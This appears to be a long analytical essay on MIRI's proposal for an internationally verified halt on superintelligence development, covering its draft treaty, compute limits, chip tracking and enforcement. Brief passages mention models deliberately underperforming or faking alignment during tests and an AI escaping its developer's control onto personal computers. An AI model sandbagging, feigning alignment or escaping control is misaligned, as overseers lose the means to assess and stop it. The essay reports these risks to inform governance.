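Barnett and Scher don't set out their case as a list of premises, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can now show that a superintelligence would be safe, so no developer could meet an adequate safety standard for one.
2. Developers will probably build one within years or decades unless something stops them.
3. Rules that let development continue on conditions would therefore let the catastrophe happen.
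4. Researchers may need decades to learn how to build a superintelligence safely.
5. Governments therefore need the power to stop development everywhere, and to keep it stopped for that long.

The first step requires less pessimism than MIRI's leaders have expressed. Barnett and Scher write that it is "unclear exactly how hard" alignment is, and that solving it may take decades. Someone could agree with both statements and still put the chance of extinction well below 90%. But they also call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They don't argue for that at length, and instead refer readers to earlier work, including the paper Barnett wrote with Jeremy Gillen.

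The third step is weaker than it looks. If a law forbids training a superintelligence without first proving that it will be safe, and nobody can prove that, the law is in effect a halt. Barnett and Scher's halt would also be conditional, since development could resume once there was good reason for confidence. Conditional rules fail to prevent the catastrophe only if the conditions are too easy to meet, regulators can't tell whether a developer has met them, or some developers escape the rules.

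OpenAI's recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, shows why the wording of the conditions matters. It would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. MIRI could accept almost the same wording. But OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and expects the limits to change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Whether its rule would stop anyone depends on who decides which safeguards are sufficient.

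The team has a good argument that regulators couldn't tell how capable a model is. Finding out the most a model can do, known as elicitation, involves better prompts, extra training, added software and more computing time. Scher argues in an online comment that nobody has done this thoroughly for any current model. His example is the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the original training compute, could get today's best AIs to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. He thinks most people worried about AI would call this claim false, but he knows of no way to show that it is.

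Scher thinks the last model whose abilities researchers fully drew out was BERT, a Google language model that thousands of them spent years working with, starting around 2018. Companies now replace their best models every few months, and researchers move on to the new ones. A regulator who allowed any model below a given level of ability would therefore rely on tests that measure only the abilities testers have found so far. In the April 2026 post, MIRI adds that a model might underperform on purpose or pretend to be aligned during testing, as some models already have.

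Scher's argument also raises a problem for a halt. If existing models could automate most AI research after a few years of work, stopping new training runs would not remove that danger. Barnett and Scher partly allow for this by saying that a halt might have to cover deployment and further training of existing models as well as new ones.

Soares reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks powerful AI would be hard to control. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, he would rather prevent potentially catastrophic systems from being developed than rely on controlling them once they are powerful. He wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to focus on specialised uses, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

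### What the argument needs besides pessimism

Barnett and Scher think alignment is difficult and that dangerous systems could arrive in the 2020s. Someone who agreed with them about alignment but expected much slower progress could reasonably choose gradual regulation for now, because governments would have time to begin with weak rules and strengthen them as researchers learned more.

Governments must also be able to enforce a halt. Barnett and Scher rely mainly on compute for this, because large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, advanced training needs many of them, and only a few companies make them. They warn in MIRI's agenda that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and that more countries could learn to make their own. Because enforcement depends on chips, governments have a reason to start early, even if they don't intend to stop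 anything yet.

Then other countries have to agree. The United States could halt on its own for a while if it had a large lead, and use the time to negotiate. With a small lead, it would have to bring in China from the start. Barnett and Scher give two precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. They admit that neither is a close match. AI will probably be very useful economically and militarily up to the point where development has to stop, and a data centre that could train a dangerous model can also do harmless work.

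They call winning broad support from decision makers the hardest hurdle. Scher became somewhat more hopeful after a government action, which he took as evidence that a government can act quickly to restrain AI development. He added that lasting pauses could still be much harder.

Whoever controls an Off Switch must not abuse it. Barnett and Scher think the danger is smaller if many countries build the system together, under a treaty that binds them all equally, than if one country wins a race and imposes a halt on the rest. They still rate the risk of lock-in as "Mid", no better than under Light-Touch. Someone who feared dictatorship more than misaligned AI could read the same table and hesitate to support a halt.

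Someone can think a halt would be the best outcome and still object to putting nearly all their effort into it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has objected in this way to people who urge companies and countries to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. According to the blogger thezvi, who attacks the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he thinks, many of humanity's chances lie in making AI companies take alignment seriously. Thezvi says Alexander also thinks that demanding unilateral stops damages those chances, and makes sense only on assumptions such as alignment being "highly doomed".

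The team wants an international halt, so Alexander's objection doesn't apply to it directly, but the objection helps show where extreme pessimism matters. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% can want a halt, but they would need to be much more pessimistic to think there is little point in preparing for the possibility that no halt comes.

Barnett and Scher do prepare to some extent for a US National Project, although they call that strategy "reckless and dangerous". They group their most important questions under 18 headings, four of which name the project. One covers which safety research the project should give to its AIs once they can do such work, and another covers how it could gain a decisive advantage over other countries. They say they want to make a very unsafe project marginally safer.

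### Did pessimism set the priorities?

The team has explicitly given pessimism as its reason. In MIRI's agenda, Barnett and Scher say they focus on an Off Switch because they believe an eventual halt is the best way to reduce the risk of losing control to misaligned AI. In the introduction to one of his posts, Abecassis calls it extremely reckless to build AI more intelligent than all humans with anything like current technical understanding, and says that MIRI and others proposed an immediate halt to address this. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a possible treaty, Scher (2025) gives the need for time to develop safe practices as one motive. MIRI's *Summary* of the team's draft international agreement begins by saying that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI by present methods, and that people have "accordingly"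 called for a ban.

Other documents include reasons that don't depend on alignment. In the abstract of the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues list geopolitical instability and misuse alongside misaligned superintelligence. Barnett and Scher say an Off Switch would help against terrorism and political instability even if alignment turned out not to be a problem. They wrote partly for the US national security community, which already worries about both, so these arguments may reflect that audience's concerns more than the team's own reasons for wanting a halt.

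Misuse and war also give governments a reason to build some of the systems a halt would need. An official who wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists needs to know who has the chips and what they are doing with them. But that official could be satisfied with good security and selective restrictions. Only the fear of losing control of AI would justify stopping every country, including one's own, for decades.

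In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier AI. Changes in politics explain the timing better than pessimism does, because the hope was new, while MIRI had already been pessimistic for years.

The staff's training probably explains some of the choice of subjects. In a comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, a reader guessed that the new priorities must have been painful for technical people who had devoted their lives to finding a technical solution. Governance research gave such people work that still used their skills. Barnett and Scher sorted their research questions partly by whether their team was well placed to answer them. They left some for AI developers and others for people inside the US government, such as how to respond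 to violations of an agreement and which diplomatic back-channels might calm a crisis. Pessimism about alignment is as good a reason to study diplomacy as to study chips, but a small group of technically trained researchers is more likely to have something useful to say about chips.

Another reason was that few policy groups in 2024 seem to have started from the view that alignment is very hard, that tests of dangerous abilities aren't enough and that the world needs a moratorium. Barnett and Scher complain that earlier accounts of how the world might survive the arrival of advanced AI are often vague, and say that plans for an Off Switch lack a concrete goal. This helps explain why they put so much effort into designing an Off Switch.

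Pessimism about alignment is a good explanation for why the team wants a halt at all, but a poor one for why its programme changed when it did. MIRI was already very pessimistic in April 2024, when little of the team's planned work required a halt. A year later, the team wanted an Off Switch and a halt, although MIRI's view of alignment had changed much less than the team's programme. Thiergart, who had preferred work on standards, left at about the same time.

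### Support for measures short of a halt

The team wants a halt, but it has also worked on milder measures. In 2024 it commented on a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. It also commented on NIST AI 800-1, a draft of voluntary guidance on how developers should manage the misuse of their models. Both measures would have let AI development continue. The comments show that the team thought the measures were worth improving, but not that it thought they would be enough.

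The team was more enthusiastic about a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. In November 2025 it called the bill "an exciting step" toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks, according to MIRI's index. Running the evaluations would also give the government staff and information that it would need if it ever wanted to stop such systems.

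Barnett and Scher describe their questions about Light-Touch as largely about improving the situation through small interventions, or moving from it to another strategy. These interventions include giving the government access to information about AI companies, improving security and reducing racing between American companies. They also suggest that an Off Switch could have several levels, with longer or wider halts at the higher ones, and ask whether a first version could operate in the United States alone. On this view, a reporting rule or a security standard has some value of its own, and more if it can later become part of an Off Switch.

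By April 2026, MIRI had called a global halt "the only sufficient response" and said that governments should start with an Off Switch if a halt wasn't politically feasible yet. Its case for verification is broader, since its analysis page presents verification as necessary if world leaders agree to "halt or limit" AI development. Inspectors who can check that nobody is training a model could often also check that nobody is training one above an agreed size.

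In June 2026, MIRI reported that Anthropic, whose plans are much less pessimistic, thought the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or pause it for a while. Anthropic continues to build frontier models, but the option it endorsed is close to what Barnett and Scher had asked for as a fallback a year earlier. This suggests that people can want an Off Switch without sharing MIRI's view of alignment, if they have enough doubt to think that somebody might one day have to use it.

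The most recent statement came in autumn 2026, after companies and their employees had begun to call for pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier development without a stop. Scher wrote it, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on behalf of MIRI, whereas the 2025 agenda had given only the team's position. Scher opens by saying that MIRI has warned of extinction from superintelligent AI for over two decades, and that the policy world has only recently become aware of the danger. This opening concerns political opportunity as much as alignment, and it doesn't change the preference MIRI stated in April, which was for a halt if governments will agree to one and otherwise for the means to order one later.

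## What would a halt prohibit, and what must exist before one can be ordered?

A halt on the team's terms would stop countries from training general-purpose AI models as large as the leading ones of 2025. It would also stop researchers from finding ways to get the same results with fewer chips. People could keep using most of the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues wrote these terms into a fifteen-article draft agreement in November 2025. They call its numbers best guesses and expect real negotiators to spread the contents over several treaties. The limits were the same when MIRI summarised the draft in May 2026.

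### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would start the agreement and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The council would act only by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, approving training runs and updating the technical limits. The council would appoint the body's Director-General, who could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

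Other countries could join, but with far less influence. The council could ignore any amendments they recommended, while an amendment the council agreed on would bind everyone. Scher and colleagues say this reflects who leads in AI, and that fewer vetoes make it easier to change the rules quickly.

Taiwan is a difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its diplomatic status is delicate. The draft's answer is modeled on nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not currently a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues think something similar could work for chip factories.

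### Limits on training and chips

The main rule would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval beforehand and monitoring throughout. Smaller runs would need neither.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the ban would allow. One was DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models are available for anyone to download, so no government could recall them. The draft instead limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, so that people could still use the old models but not improve them much.

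A separate rule in the draft covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a facility that the country had declared to the technical body and opened to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

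Chip factories would also be monitored. Members could generally sell AI chips to each other, but not to countries outside the agreement. The council could limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a stockpile, withdraw, and start a large project before anyone reacted.

### Three training runs

The draft's appendix estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, assuming realistic but efficient use of the chips. These estimates give the approximate sizes of three hypothetical runs.

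| Run | Size in FLOP | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s for three days | 4 × 10²¹ | No report or approval, and the owner need not declare the chips |
| 1,000 H100s for one day | 9 × 10²² | A report beforehand, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| 10,000 H100s for ten days | 9 × 10²⁴ | The developer may not start |

The smallest run might take place in a well-funded university lab. After a little over a week, it would pass 10²² FLOP and need approval, although no inspector would be monitoring the chips. It would take two years to reach the amount of compute at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues accept this gap in monitoring because smaller clusters are hard to find and they don't want inspectors to search hobbyists' homes.

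For the middle run, a company would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The inspectors couldn't take any data away. The technical body could then ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

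The rule would be stricter if the company were improving an existing model. One day of further training on those 1,000 chips would still be within the limits, but two days would come to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft forbids for an existing model but would allow for a new one with approval.

The technical body could allow the largest training runs only as part of activities it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. An inspector could not approve one just because the developer had a good safety record.

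### Restricted research and the AI that remains

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or otherwise get around the limits
- better ways to make AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody in a member country may do, fund, teach or publish. Each country would need an agency to talk to researchers in related fields, punish violations and collect reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work and place auditors in some organisations.

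Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and makers of chips and chip equipment employ around a million. Watching the companies' staff would be much easier than watching everyone who might have a useful idea.

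Companies could keep offering existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. Scientists could still develop AI for a particular purpose, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it didn't advance general abilities. This is more permissive than the word "halt" suggests, but it assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that those models could do much to help build a superintelligence, though Scher thinks nobody knows the upper limit of what today's models could do.

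### Disputes, withdrawal and the end of the halt

If one country suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council could also order a "challenge inspection", with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

But the council needs consensus for all of this, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving both everything the technical body collects. In practice, the two would have to hold each other to the agreement, and the council would be useful mainly against other countries.

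A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is stricter than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They also point out that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The agreement has no end date. The team suggests that world leaders might lift it once alignment researchers have spent years solving relevant problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

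It is less clear how researchers would meet the alignment condition during a halt. New alignment methods are often new training methods, so the technical body would have to decide whether each one also made AI more capable. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but it doesn't describe a research programme that could build the track record it requires.

### How pessimism about alignment shaped the terms

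Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. So they limit training FLOP instead, and they set the limit low because one that is too high could be disastrous, while one that is too low would only deprive the world of some useful models. This makes sense if the first dangerous model might be misaligned and impossible to stop. Someone who expected people to survive early failures could set the limit above today's largest models, test each new one, and lower the limit if the tests went badly.

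The team would limit research because it expects the halt to be long. It cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 59,000 over ten years. Matching a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would then take less than five hours on a single H100, and governments would have to monitor people's home computers. If you thought two or three years would be enough to solve alignment, you could leave research alone and lower the training threshold each year instead.

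They also make no exception for a trusted developer, because they believe that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". A less pessimistic policymaker could license a careful company, as OpenAI's proposal for thresholds with safeguards might, or let one laboratory build AI to automate alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that automation "might work" if companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful. But they think early systems might be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to use.

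A less pessimistic drafter could also have included an end date. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with racing, but they want to prepare in case it isn't enough. Since only consensus can loosen the rules, the halt would continue if the United States and China disagreed about whether alignment was solved, whereas a halt with an end date would expire unless they agreed to extend it.

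Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough for governments to act, and they cite experts who hold roughly that view, so the draft doesn't rely on MIRI's most extreme estimates. This is a good argument for drastic action but a weaker one for these particular terms, because someone who thinks the chance of survival is 90% has more to lose from decades without new general-purpose AI and more reason to try a shorter pause first.

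The team considered the strictest design available, which was to destroy the existing chips and close the factories. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough computing power for a secret project. The team rejected this design because they thought inspectors could monitor the chips and people would benefit from using them. Pessimism about alignment explains why the draft has to stop new AI everywhere, but the decision to leave the chips running was a compromise between safety, usefulness and what governments might accept.

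### What governments would have to build first

Governments couldn't enforce any of this tomorrow, even if they agreed to it. Four months before the draft, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out what they would need. (This is MIRI's Peter Barnett again.) They name three capacities that the authorities might need:

- restricting training, for example with a limit on FLOP
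- restricting inference, which means running a finished model, to prevent misuse or uncontrolled automated research
- restricting post-training, the further training of a finished model

Which of these matters most depends on when governments act. If no dangerous model exists yet, limits on training might be enough. Once one exists, governments have to stop people from running it, and a model that has leaked onto the internet is much harder to control than a data centre.

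Barnett and colleagues list dozens of measures that would support these capacities, sort them into six groups, and grade how ready each one is. Here are some examples.

| Group | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that securely report their location |
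| Making chips | Spotting new factories, verifiably closing old ones | Inspecting factories, controlling equipment | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Monitoring compute | Setting FLOP thresholds | Setting thresholds for abilities | Controls inside chips, limits on consumer computers |
| Monitoring developers | Outside evaluations, whistleblowing | Auditors inside companies | AI systems that act as auditors |
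| Limiting the spread of models | Restricting open release | Protecting models from theft | Models that run only on certain hardware |
| Controlling research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | |

The last column lists the work governments would have to start years before a halt. Scher and colleagues rely on a Center for a New American Security estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Replacing existing chips with secure ones might then take another four years, although the team hopes engineers could modify existing chips in one or two if governments were already tracking them. A government that wanted these controls in 2030 would therefore have to start now, and might still miss that date.

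The draft agreement avoids waiting for them by putting inspectors in the data centres, but it still needs trained inspectors, secure facilities, new laws and a fairly complete list of chips. In the appendix's timetable, governments would be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth. They could only do this if they had already spent time finding those clusters. Clusters of between 16 and 100 would take up to two years to find, but Article V gives countries just 120 days to find and consolidate everything above 16. Unless the deadline or the timetable changed, many countries would break the agreement in its first year.

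Barnett and colleagues also discuss emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped its developer's control. If it's running in known data centres, shutting it down is fairly straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, the researchers aren't sure anyone could stop it. They suggest researching options such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Such options show why they want an Off Switch in place before an emergency.

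Under another of their plans, which would need less preparation, governments would stop the production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify this without knowing what any existing chip was doing. Chips already in use would keep running, so the sooner governments stopped production, the longer they would delay dangerous AI. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

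MIRI's writers disagree somewhat about whether to start with smaller steps. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping the option of a shutdown open, since the situation is already "clearly out-of-hand". MIRI's summary of the team's draft describes a more gradual possible path. It begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come only after the two countries have tested ways to verify them.

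### Countries that stay outside

A country that didn't sign could keep building AI while the members paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

In a November 2025 post on this objection, MIRI admits that a pause without global coverage can't completely remove the danger. It also describes subtler problems. Researchers could move abroad and take their knowledge with them. Members could secretly do their work in a country without inspectors. Companies outside the pause could undercut those inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave.

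The team expects a lack of chips to be the main constraint on countries that don't join. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. If these countries and China joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make competitive chips. The chips that outsiders already had would wear out. Members would get access to shared computing power and help with costs, while non-members would face sanctions and bans on the AI services they sell. Researchers who moved abroad to continue prohibited work would risk arrest.

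This is a strong argument against a poor country with few chips. It's weaker against a rich one that already has many, which is why MIRI calls it vital that such countries join. It has little force if the country that stays outside is the United States or China. On the forum LessWrong, eva b presents an agreement meant to address this gap, in which middle powers would first form a coalition, then use trade restrictions to push others, including the superpowers, to accept verification rules like MIRI's.

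MIRI's post suggests that adherence to a halt should be at least as good as for the NPT, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By that standard the NPT's record would be a failure, so either a halt would need better enforcement than the NPT has had, or superintelligence would have to be much harder to copy than nuclear weapons.

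Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across all kinds of thinking). It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

The team partly agrees about the precedents. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposal to a military alliance between rivals against a common enemy, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Nonproliferation tries to keep dangerous technology away from the wrong people, while the team wants to stop everyone, including superpowers, from creating it. The comparison makes cooperation between the United States and China easier to imagine. But the enemies in these examples had visible armies, whereas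 governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat. By MIRI's own dates, none of the alliances it lists lasted more than ten years, and the halt might have to last for decades.

### Enforcement by force

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could sabotage an AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb the data centre. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and allows them against members and non-members. They must be proportionate to the threat and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain what it's doing and stop once the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

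Scher and colleagues reply to critics that states already carry out sabotage and airstrikes. Their examples include the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation. They think putting the rules in writing would deter cheats and make misuse less likely.

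Written rules would probably help among members, who would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. But a country that never signed would have made no such promise and might retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The draft also lets a single member act on "credible evidence" without asking the council first, so a mistake by one intelligence service could start a war. Its definitions make this more likely because they treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a company only wanted to make a better translation program.

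Whether a strike on a data centre is worth the risk of war depends heavily on how likely you think it is that the forbidden project would kill everyone. A limited strike could be the safer choice if you put the chance at 90%, but at 1% it would be very hard to justify bombing a nuclear power's data centre.

### Freedom of research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend these as a practical necessity, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on computing power. They hope the harm outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within the field.

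The team has American precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, the law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it. A law against publishing an algorithm would probably face the same challenge, and far more people work on algorithms than ever worked on bombs. For voluntary restraint, the team's preferred precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

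The boundary between permitted and prohibited research would also cause problems. The draft permits AI for scientific discovery but forbids methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI, and the same idea can advance both. The technical body could redraw the boundary to keep up with the science, but a researcher could then start a project legally and find it prohibited a year later.

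### Concentrated power

A system that tracks chips, monitors training and interviews researchers could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risks that inspections would leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They suggest limiting each agency's powers, making the rules transparent and sharing control between countries, though the draft shares control mainly between two governments, one of which is a one-party state.

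Their main reply is that the alternative would be worse. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If that superintelligence were aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and they might be impossible to remove.

That reply works only if somebody aligns a superintelligence, which the team thinks is unlikely. If alignment fails, those few people won't rule anything, because they will have lost control of the AI along with everyone else. So the argument should worry optimists about alignment more than it worries the team. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment has good reason to ask who would give the AI its orders, and might support a halt until there was a better answer than the head of the first company to succeed.

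## How could governments check that a halt was being kept?

If the United States and China agreed to stop training large models, each would want evidence that the other had stopped. Spies and satellites could supply some of it. For the rest, each country would have to let foreign inspectors into its chip factories and data centres without giving away military or commercial secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both needs in its definition of verification: one party can attest to what another is doing with AI, and the checks don't weaken the AI system's security or expose proprietary information.

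*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the team's longest study of the problem, was written before the team had settled on a halt. It works through three example tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that test results come from the model a country says it tested. It mentions a global pause only as one of several more ambitious goals for later work.

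They have in mind a cheating government that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on avoiding detection. They want verification to make a forbidden project enormously harder, for example by slowing it more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch a three-month training run to 25 years.

### Why chips

Developing a frontier model takes ideas, data, skilled people and a great many chips, and the chips are by far the easiest to count. An algorithm may fit on a few pages. A finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can copy again, so no inspection could prove that every copy was gone. But a chip is in one place at a time, and its owner can't duplicate it. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, and Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat these chips as seriously as nuclear materials.

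The Technical Governance Team admits that a lost chip would be hard to find because it looks like any other computer from a distance, so it would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Power use alone wouldn't reveal the cluster, because around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity and most data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Yet those 5,000 chips would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days at the speeds given in its appendix.

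*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a paper by other researchers, sorts ten methods into three groups by the cooperation they need: some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need rules about hardware. Scher and Thiergart would use all three kinds, but they doubt that intelligence agencies could find hidden chips reliably enough for a treaty to depend on those agencies.

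### Following the chips

Tracking chips would start with production records. Chipmakers would register their factories, and inspectors and cameras would monitor how many chips were made. Companies would then document each transfer of a chip until it reached a data centre. Governments would also track the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this could prevent secret chip production for years.

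Owners would declare their chips to a central registry and update it whenever they sold or moved one. Registering new chips is fairly easy, but registering old ones is much harder. Millions of AI chips already existed in November 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Governments would have to build one from owners' declarations, intelligence, informants and help from the few companies that had made the chips.

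A chip could also help to report its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. The method is imprecise, which may make it more acceptable to a country willing to reveal which region a chip is in but not which building.

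In a location check, the chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of that key. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart could not tell whether its protection would withstand an attack by a capable state. In 2024 they thought location checks would take two to four years to prepare.

Inspectors could start sooner. They would visit declared sites, count the chips and check the identifiers of a random sample against the registry. Between visits, cameras would record the chips, and both countries would monitor what passed through the gates, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at certain missile plants under the START treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a registry and a count would take less than a year to set up, and that jointly monitored gates would take less than two years.

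Moving chips into fewer buildings would reduce the number of sites to guard. A treaty would also need fewer members if fewer countries had large numbers of chips. Export controls already help limit how many do, so a policy that the United States adopted to stay ahead of China could also make an agreement with China easier to check.

A small error in the count could matter a great deal under a strict halt. Suppose a country owned a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day and 10²⁶ in less than four months.

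### What are the declared chips doing?

Inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing whether it is training a model or answering a customer's question, because both use the same basic arithmetic. The simplest way to prove that chips aren't being used for prohibited training is to switch them off. Inspectors could confirm this from the power supply, but the draft agreement would leave most chips running.

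Inspectors could also read the code, which would need little new technology. But they would see the model and the methods behind it, which Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Most research on verification is about ways to check compliance while revealing less. Some of the options are listed below, with Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of the time each would need.

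| Method | What it would show | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Records of everything the chips do | What the operator claims | Less than 1 year |
| Re-running samples of the recorded work | Whether the claims are true | 1 to 5 years |
| Comparing power use and traffic with a known pattern | Whether the chips are still doing approved work | Less than 2 years |
| Limiting traffic between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently train one model together | Less than 2 years |
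| Chips that are good only at running models | That large-scale training would be impractical | 1 to 4 years |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Whatever both sides program it to check or block | 2 to 5 years |

Inspectors would pick short stretches of a recorded training run and repeat them in a data centre both sides trusted. If the results matched, the inspectors could believe the record. They would then add up all the confirmed work and check whether the remaining chip time was enough for a forbidden run.

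This accounting is difficult. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who honestly reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The unexplained difference is five times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft agreement would allow for a new run, so an inspector could not ignore it, as they could if the limit were 10²⁷.

With the known-pattern method, an inspector would need to see the code only briefly. The inspector would check the code to confirm that the chips were running an approved job, and record their power use and network traffic as they ran it. After that, the inspector would need only the measurements, and would ask to see the code again if they changed.

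### Slowing the connections between chips

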